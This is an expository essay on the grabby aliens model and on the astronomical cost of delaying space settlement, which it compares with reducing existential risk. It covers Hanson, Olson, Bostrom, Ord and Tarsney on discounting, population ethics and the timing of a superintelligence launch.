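Even if humanity were perfectly united, another civilisation might already have settled part of the affectable universe. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how soon this would happen. The paper calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls and lasts until another such civilisation displaces it. No rival grabby civilisation can begin inside its territory. The model has three parameters: how quickly the chance of a grabby civilisation appearing rises with time, how common such civilisations are, and how fast they expand.

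The first parameter comes from the idea that life must pass through several very unlikely steps before it produces an advanced civilisation. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the available time makes success 64 times as likely. On a planet where life completes every step, the steps and the habitable time left afterwards should all have about the same average length. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years, so each interval should average about 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. Life appeared after roughly 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12.5 steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle estimate of n and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.

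The estimate of how common grabby civilisations are assumes that humanity has some chance of becoming one soon and that today is a typical date for this to happen. This assumption fixes the rate to within about a factor of two, and it does not require humanity actually to expand.

They estimate the speed from the empty sky. A civilisation that started a time t ago has already arrived here if it began within a distance wt, and we can see it if it began within ct, where w is its speed and c is the speed of light. The visible region is (c/w)³ times as large. If civilisations appear at random and a share F of space is still empty, the chance that an observer in empty space sees none of them is therefore

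F^((c/w)³ − 1).

The stretching of space affects light and settlers alike, so the ratio still holds. With 60% of space empty, an observer in an empty region has an 83% chance of seeing no civilisations if they expand at 90% of light speed, 50% at three-quarters, 3% at half and about two in a million at a third. We see none, which suggests that civilisations expand quickly or are rare.

The physicist S. Jay Olson had used this reasoning in earlier models. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), spheres of settled space appear at random and grow like bubbles in a boiling liquid. The model's only free parameters are a speed and an appearance rate. The rate varies over time according to a fixed history of when life could arise, which is more detailed than the simple power of time that Hanson and colleagues use. In *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back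 of an envelope* (2018), Olson had already derived formulas simple enough to solve by hand, and found that we might see no civilisations beyond the Milky Way even if they had filled a substantial part of the universe.

Hanson and colleagues argue from the power law that if planets around small, long-lived stars are habitable, more than 99% of advanced life should appear later than today, which makes humanity surprisingly early. Grabby civilisations would explain our early arrival, because they would fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40–50% of space and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

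### How much volume a meeting would cost

The table shows how much of the affectable universe settlers could take if they left now and met rivals in every direction at the same time.

| Billion years until the meeting | Share settled at light speed | Share settled at half light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0002% | 0.00002% |
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.02% |
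| 5 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9% | 1.1% |
| No meeting | 100% | 12.5% |

The loss is so large because most of what settlers could reach is far away and would take them a long time to get to. They would meet their first rival in one direction while still expanding in others, so their final share would be somewhat higher than the table gives for the date of the first meeting. Hanson and colleagues expect each civilisation to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At their galaxy density, which is roughly twice Ord's, the affectable universe contains about 38 billion galaxies, so even 30 million is less than 0.1% of the total.

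A civilisation from Earth could get a much larger share of space if it had fewer rivals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* describes one simulated universe with about 7,000 grabby civilisations in each volume the size of the observable universe. There, a civilisation from Earth would get about 0.1% of the region it could otherwise affect. In another simulated universe, with 150 per volume, it would expand at 85% of light speed and get 31% of that region, about half of what it could settle at that speed with no rivals.

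### Doubts about the forecast

The conclusion that rivals exist depends on how we reason from our own existence. Hanson and colleagues in effect treat humanity as a random pick from all civilisations that have not yet started to expand. Center on Long-Term Risk applied the same rule to a wide range of assumptions about life and reached the opposite result, with about 85% confidence that we will never meet a grabby civilisation. With the same astronomical evidence, a rule that favours universes containing more observers like us makes it almost certain that there are many grabby civilisations. Under the first rule, the answer also depends on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, because humanity is not unusually early if they can't.

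Center on Long-Term Risk also finds that Hanson and colleagues use comparison groups inconsistently. They compare Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long when they estimate the number of hard steps, but compare humanity with civilisations on all planets when they argue that we are early. If they used only Earth-like planets throughout, humanity would no longer look particularly early, and there would be less need for grabby civilisations as an explanation.

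*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes the hard steps, arguing that the timing of our arrival may not require any unlikely steps and that the evolution of beings like us may have been fairly predictable. That would undermine the power law, and the forecast of when we would meet expanding civilisations would need a new basis. Such civilisations would still be possible, since Olson's models work with other histories of life.

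### What searches have ruled out

Infrared telescopes could detect the waste heat of a civilisation that used most of a galaxy's starlight. The Ĝ survey looked for this heat in about 100,000 galaxies and, as Center on Long-Term Risk reports, found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. If the galaxies were independent samples, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 33,000 contains such a civilisation. But a grabby civilisation would fill whole neighbourhoods of galaxies, so the samples are not independent and the survey is weaker evidence than this calculation implies. It also does not rule out civilisations that use half of the starlight, or that began after the light we now see left their galaxies.

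Hanson's 1998 paper cites a search of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that any surrounding material radiating at around room temperature absorbed less than 1% of each star's light. That is evidence against Dyson swarms around those stars. It doesn't rule out the wildfire in Hanson's original model, because racers would have moved on without building anything so large. It is harder to reconcile with his later view that people who stayed behind would soon fill the region.

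*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without producing much visible waste heat, so the searches are evidence only against bright, galaxy-wide civilisations. This is possible, but the machines would have to leave most starlight unused, and a single group that used it could become visible across an entire galaxy. Hanson and colleagues accept that settled space might look only slightly different from empty space. In that case we could no longer infer a high expansion speed from the empty sky, and they suggest looking for long circular arcs where settled regions border empty ones.

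Searches for small probes have barely begun. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Some researchers conclude from the lack of visitors that we are alone, but Vidal and colleagues reply that nobody has looked systematically. On Earth, erosion and the movement of continents would probably have destroyed any artefact more than about 4 million years old. The Moon preserves objects much better, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* points to a proposal to search existing photographs of its surface for alien technology.

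## What these limits imply about the cost of delay

If people settle other stars, starting later will leave them with less. How much less depends on which growth regime takes up most of the future. If value grew by 2% a year until a fixed end date, starting a year late would lose about 2% of the total value. If growth instead turned cubic and then levelled off for a billion years, the same delay would lose about a billionth of the total.

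### Lives lost per second

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it contains 10¹³ stars, that computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated people, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. With ten billion biological humans per star instead, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives per second.

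Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) matters more than speeding up technological progress, even though these numbers seem to make faster progress the most important cause. His reason is that a delay loses a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. That figure fits a future that lasts at least a billion years, since 10 million years is 1% of a billion. The number of stars doesn't affect the answer, because more stars would increase the losses from delay and extinction in the same proportion.

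Many writers now use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from failing to expand rather than the loss from expanding late, according to an Effective Altruism Forum entry of the same name. The two losses differ enormously in size.

### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom counts unused starlight as a loss from delay. But stars turn very little of their mass into light, so a civilisation that could later use the rest would lose almost nothing from the wasted starlight. It would still lose galaxies to the expansion of space, at about one part in 5.5 billion per year. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion and notes that this means losing thousands of stars every second. He still sees little reason to hurry, because a year's wait would make up for the loss if it improved the chance of success, or the quality of what settlers achieved in each galaxy, by the same fraction.

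The table shows how the trade-off between delay and survival changes with the assumptions. The last column gives the delay that would cancel out the benefit of a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival, for a civilisation that is otherwise almost sure to survive. If its chance of survival were only 50%, it would take twice as long a delay to cancel out the same increase.

| Assumption | Share of value lost per year of delay | Delay worth one percentage point of survival |
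|---|---|---|
| Only the expansion of space reduces what settlers can use | 1 in 5.5 billion | 55 million years |
| Value stays level for a billion years, then ends on a fixed date | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Rivals stop the expansion a billion years from now | 3 in 1 billion | 3.3 million years |
| Value stays level for a million years, then ends on a fixed date | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 years |
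| Future value counts for 0.1% less each year | 1 in 1,000 | 10 years |
| Only people alive today matter, and 0.8% of them die each year | 1 in 130 | 16 months |
| Value grows by 2% a year until a fixed end date | 1 in 50 | 6 months |

The long delays in the first few rows do little harm only if waiting is safe. A civilisation with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out each year would cancel the gain by waiting about a century. The expansion of space would be the main source of loss from delay only if the yearly risk of dying out were below one in 5.5 billion. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes an earlier model in which the best time to stop waiting is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the yearly background risk.

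### Effects that wash out

All of this assumes that if people improve humanity's chances now, the improvement lasts. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks what happens if it doesn't. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would have a value of

p × ∫ [v_E + v_S n(st)] e^(−rt) dt,

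where

- p is the increase in humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years
- v_E is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, which he sets at 6 billion years of healthy life
- v_S is the yearly value of each settled star, set at 300 million years of healthy life
- n(st) is the number of stars that settlers have reached after t years at speed s, normally a tenth of light speed
- r is the yearly rate of events that wipe out the difference.

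The period in Tarsney's model starts a thousand years from now, when settlement begins, and ends when the last stars burn out. He chooses a very low p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. To get this figure, he assumes that if everyone alive worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and then works out what share of that labour $1 million would buy.

Preventing human extinction could make no lasting difference if a later catastrophe destroyed the civilisation that people had saved. The same could be true if another intelligent species on Earth, settlers from elsewhere or some other replacement would have taken humanity's place. In this model, the expanding rivals that Hanson and colleagues predict would therefore make human extinction a smaller loss, provided that their civilisation was about as valuable as ours.

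As long as the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, the integral is proportional to 1/r⁴. Making these events ten times rarer therefore multiplies the value by 10,000. If humanity never leaves the solar system, the value is proportional to 1/r, and Tarsney ends the calculation after 500 million years. The table gives his results, with the value of the health programmes set to 1.

| Yearly rate of events (r) | Value with expansion | Value without expansion |
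|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With expansion, work on existential risk does more good if r is below 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. Without expansion, r has to be below 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. Postponing settlement by 500 years barely changes this comparison, lowering the first threshold only to 0.000133. But at that rate of events, the delay would lose about 6.5% of the value.

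Tarsney assumes the galaxy's stars are spread evenly through a sphere 130,000 light years in radius, which gives about a hundredth of the real density of stars near the Sun. He accepts that this understates the early gains. Correcting it would at most roughly triple the threshold for r, because the threshold varies with the fourth root of the density.

The case for the far future becomes much stronger once Tarsney allows for uncertainty. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity expands at all, and if it does, a one in a thousand chance that r is one in a million or less. Work on existential risk is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. Tarsney also considers a 1% chance that settlers travel at 80% of light speed or faster. While still inside the galaxy, they would reach 512 times as many stars in the same time.

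He is uneasy about this result because nearly all the value comes from very unlikely outcomes. In some versions the probabilities multiply to 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and many people think it is a mistake to base any decision on such small chances. But that figure depends partly on his deliberately low p. He mentions estimates of p as high as 10⁻⁷, which would make the payoff much less unlikely.

### Why cubic growth loses to any constant discount

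The rate r works like a discount rate, because it makes each later year count for less by a constant percentage. With a yearly discount rate d, a quantity that grows with the cube of time has a discounted value proportional to

t³e^(−dt).

The cubic quantity grows at 3/t per year, and its weight shrinks at the discount rate d. Its discounted value therefore rises until t = 3/d and falls afterwards. The peak comes after 300 years at a 1% discount rate, and after 3,000 years at 0.1%. By year 10/d, or 10,000 years at 0.1%, about 99% of the total discounted value is in the past. With a 0.1% discount rate, the discounted value of an economy growing by 2% a year would rise for as long as that growth lasted, but with cubic growth, any constant positive discount rate eventually makes the discounted value fall.

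Tarsney's model closely matches the formula when r is 0.1%, with a peak after 2,975 years. The peak comes slightly early because the value of life on Earth doesn't grow. When r is one in a million, the formula gives 3 million years, but his model peaks at 1.3 million, when the settlers reach the edge of the galaxy and new stars become scarce. He suggests that people who care about the far future may need to think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

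Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that growth may be only quadratic if settlers use up a fixed stock of resources at each place and move on. Discounted value then peaks sooner, at time 2/d, where d is the discount rate.

Small changes in the discount rate can therefore matter more than any of the physical limits. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) measures the future in population-years, each equal to a year of life for everyone now alive. It values one long future at 18,967 population-years with a discount rate of 0.05% a year, but at only 95 population-years with a rate of 1.4%. With no discounting, even a one in a trillion chance of settling the galaxy would be worth at least a million population-years.

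Economists often discount future money because people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will help them less. This reason does not apply to wellbeing itself. Some people also prefer good things to come sooner. Ord rejects this preference as a reason to count later generations for less, and cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent about when others received a benefit.

Risk is a better reason, but it does not justify a constant rate when nobody knows how large the risk is. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the yearly risk is 0.1%, and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. A civilisation that survived for 10,000 years would have strong evidence that the lower risk was the true one, and its expected risk would fall to about 1 in 180,000 per year. By Tarsney's figures, the unlikely safer case would also contribute more than a billion times as much expected value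 as the likely one.

### When the end comes sooner too

Economists usually argue that faster progress is good because everyone afterwards lives in a slightly richer and healthier world. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord argues that this leaves out whether faster progress also brings humanity's end closer. Suppose humanity has four centuries left, worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, or 15 in total, and all progress then jumps ahead by a century. If the end date stays the same, the four centuries are worth 2, 4, 8 and 16, or 30. If the end also comes a century sooner, the total falls to 14, because people reach the best century earlier but lose the first one, leaving three centuries worth 2, 4 and 8.

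For a small advance δt, the change in total value is

(v_end − v_now)δt if the end date is fixed, and −v_now δt if it moves.

Here v_now and v_end are the yearly values of civilisation today and at the end. Neither result grows with the length of the future, but the value of survival does. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with its yearly value high and steady for most of that time, moving everything ahead by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks the advance would be much harder to achieve, since it might take a year's work from everyone alive.

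Physics sets some end dates. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and if dark energy is constant, the expansion of space will cut off the Local Group from the rest of the universe. Stars burn out whether or not anyone uses their light, so a civilisation that lived on starlight would have one less year at full scale for every year of delay.

If a civilisation that lived on a stock of matter or negentropy started using it a year earlier at the same rate, it would run out a year earlier. Ord includes running out of resources too soon among the endings that progress can bring forward. But an earlier start would also help the civilisation collect matter that the expansion of space would otherwise carry out of reach. If its settlers could travel at nearly the speed of light, starting a year earlier would gain it about three more galaxies in return for one year at today's level,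 which is a very good trade.

It is harder to say how faster progress affects the risk of human-made disasters. If some future invention would kill everyone soon after its discovery, faster progress would only bring that discovery forward. Ord doesn't claim that progress is bad, however, and he notes that if each stage of progress carries its own risk, jumping ahead by a year might avoid the risk from the year of progress skipped. Faster progress might also bring forward technologies that protect people from natural disasters, but natural extinction risks are low, and progress seems to be adding larger ones.

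A commenter on the Progress Forum, in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, objected that the argument seems to assume no discounting. If each century counted half as much as the one before, the four centuries in the example would be worth 4 units, and the three left after the jump would be worth 6. Ord replies that progress would then be good only because society cared less about the people who lost out at the end.

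### Counting only people alive today

Some philosophers think people have duties to those who exist, or will exist anyway, but no duty to bring more people into existence. On this view, delay is bad because people die during it, not because it prevents lives in other galaxies. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that people who hold this view should weigh speed against safety rather than always put safety first.

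His 2026 paper works this out for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that superintelligence could cure ageing. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to 1,400, which is what people could expect if they always had the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

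(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, x would have to be below 33%.

That compares launching now with never launching. If people can instead wait while safety research continues, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. Discounting tends to lengthen the best delay, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries more than the value of the next few decades. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can favour launching earlier.

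In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing AI development and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that he was examining one component of ethics, not giving his overall view. The 97% figure leaves out everyone who might live later and depends heavily on how many extra years people would gain.

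### Value that doesn't add up

Calculations like Bostrom's first one treat a future with twice as many good lives as twice as good. Many philosophers reject this, partly because it implies that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than billions of excellent ones. Ord says his formulas don't apply if what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, or if each extra life adds less value than the last.

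Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average wellbeing of 1, and future people will have an average of 2. Another 100 billion lives would raise the overall average to 1.5, and 10 trillion would raise it to 1.99. After that, further galaxies would add almost nothing to the average, so losing them through delay would hardly matter, and neither would extinction.

The average would move more slowly if animals also counted. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) notes that at any time in its recent history, the Earth has been home to trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals. If N creatures have an average wellbeing of a, adding n more with wellbeing w changes the average by

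n(w − a)/(N + n).

While n is much smaller than N, this is almost proportional to n, so an average view has nearly the same implications as one that adds up wellbeing above a. But 10³⁸ simulated people would outnumber even all the insects that have ever lived, so the two views would diverge long before settlers filled the supercluster.

If each extra life adds less value than the last, delay matters even less compared with extinction. Suppose value rises with the logarithm of the number of people who ever live, and settling the affectable universe would multiply that number by 10³⁰, or about 100 doublings. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth one doubling. Delay would cancel that gain only once the civilisation had lost half of the reachable volume, which would take nearly 4 billion years.

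Bostrom thinks his argument needs only some important part of value to add up, even if other parts, such as diversity, do not. Tarsney argues that if people weigh moral theories by how likely each is to be right, a theory that adds up value can dominate the decision even when they think it is probably wrong, because much more is at stake if it is right. He notes that philosophers disagree about whether to weigh moral theories this way.
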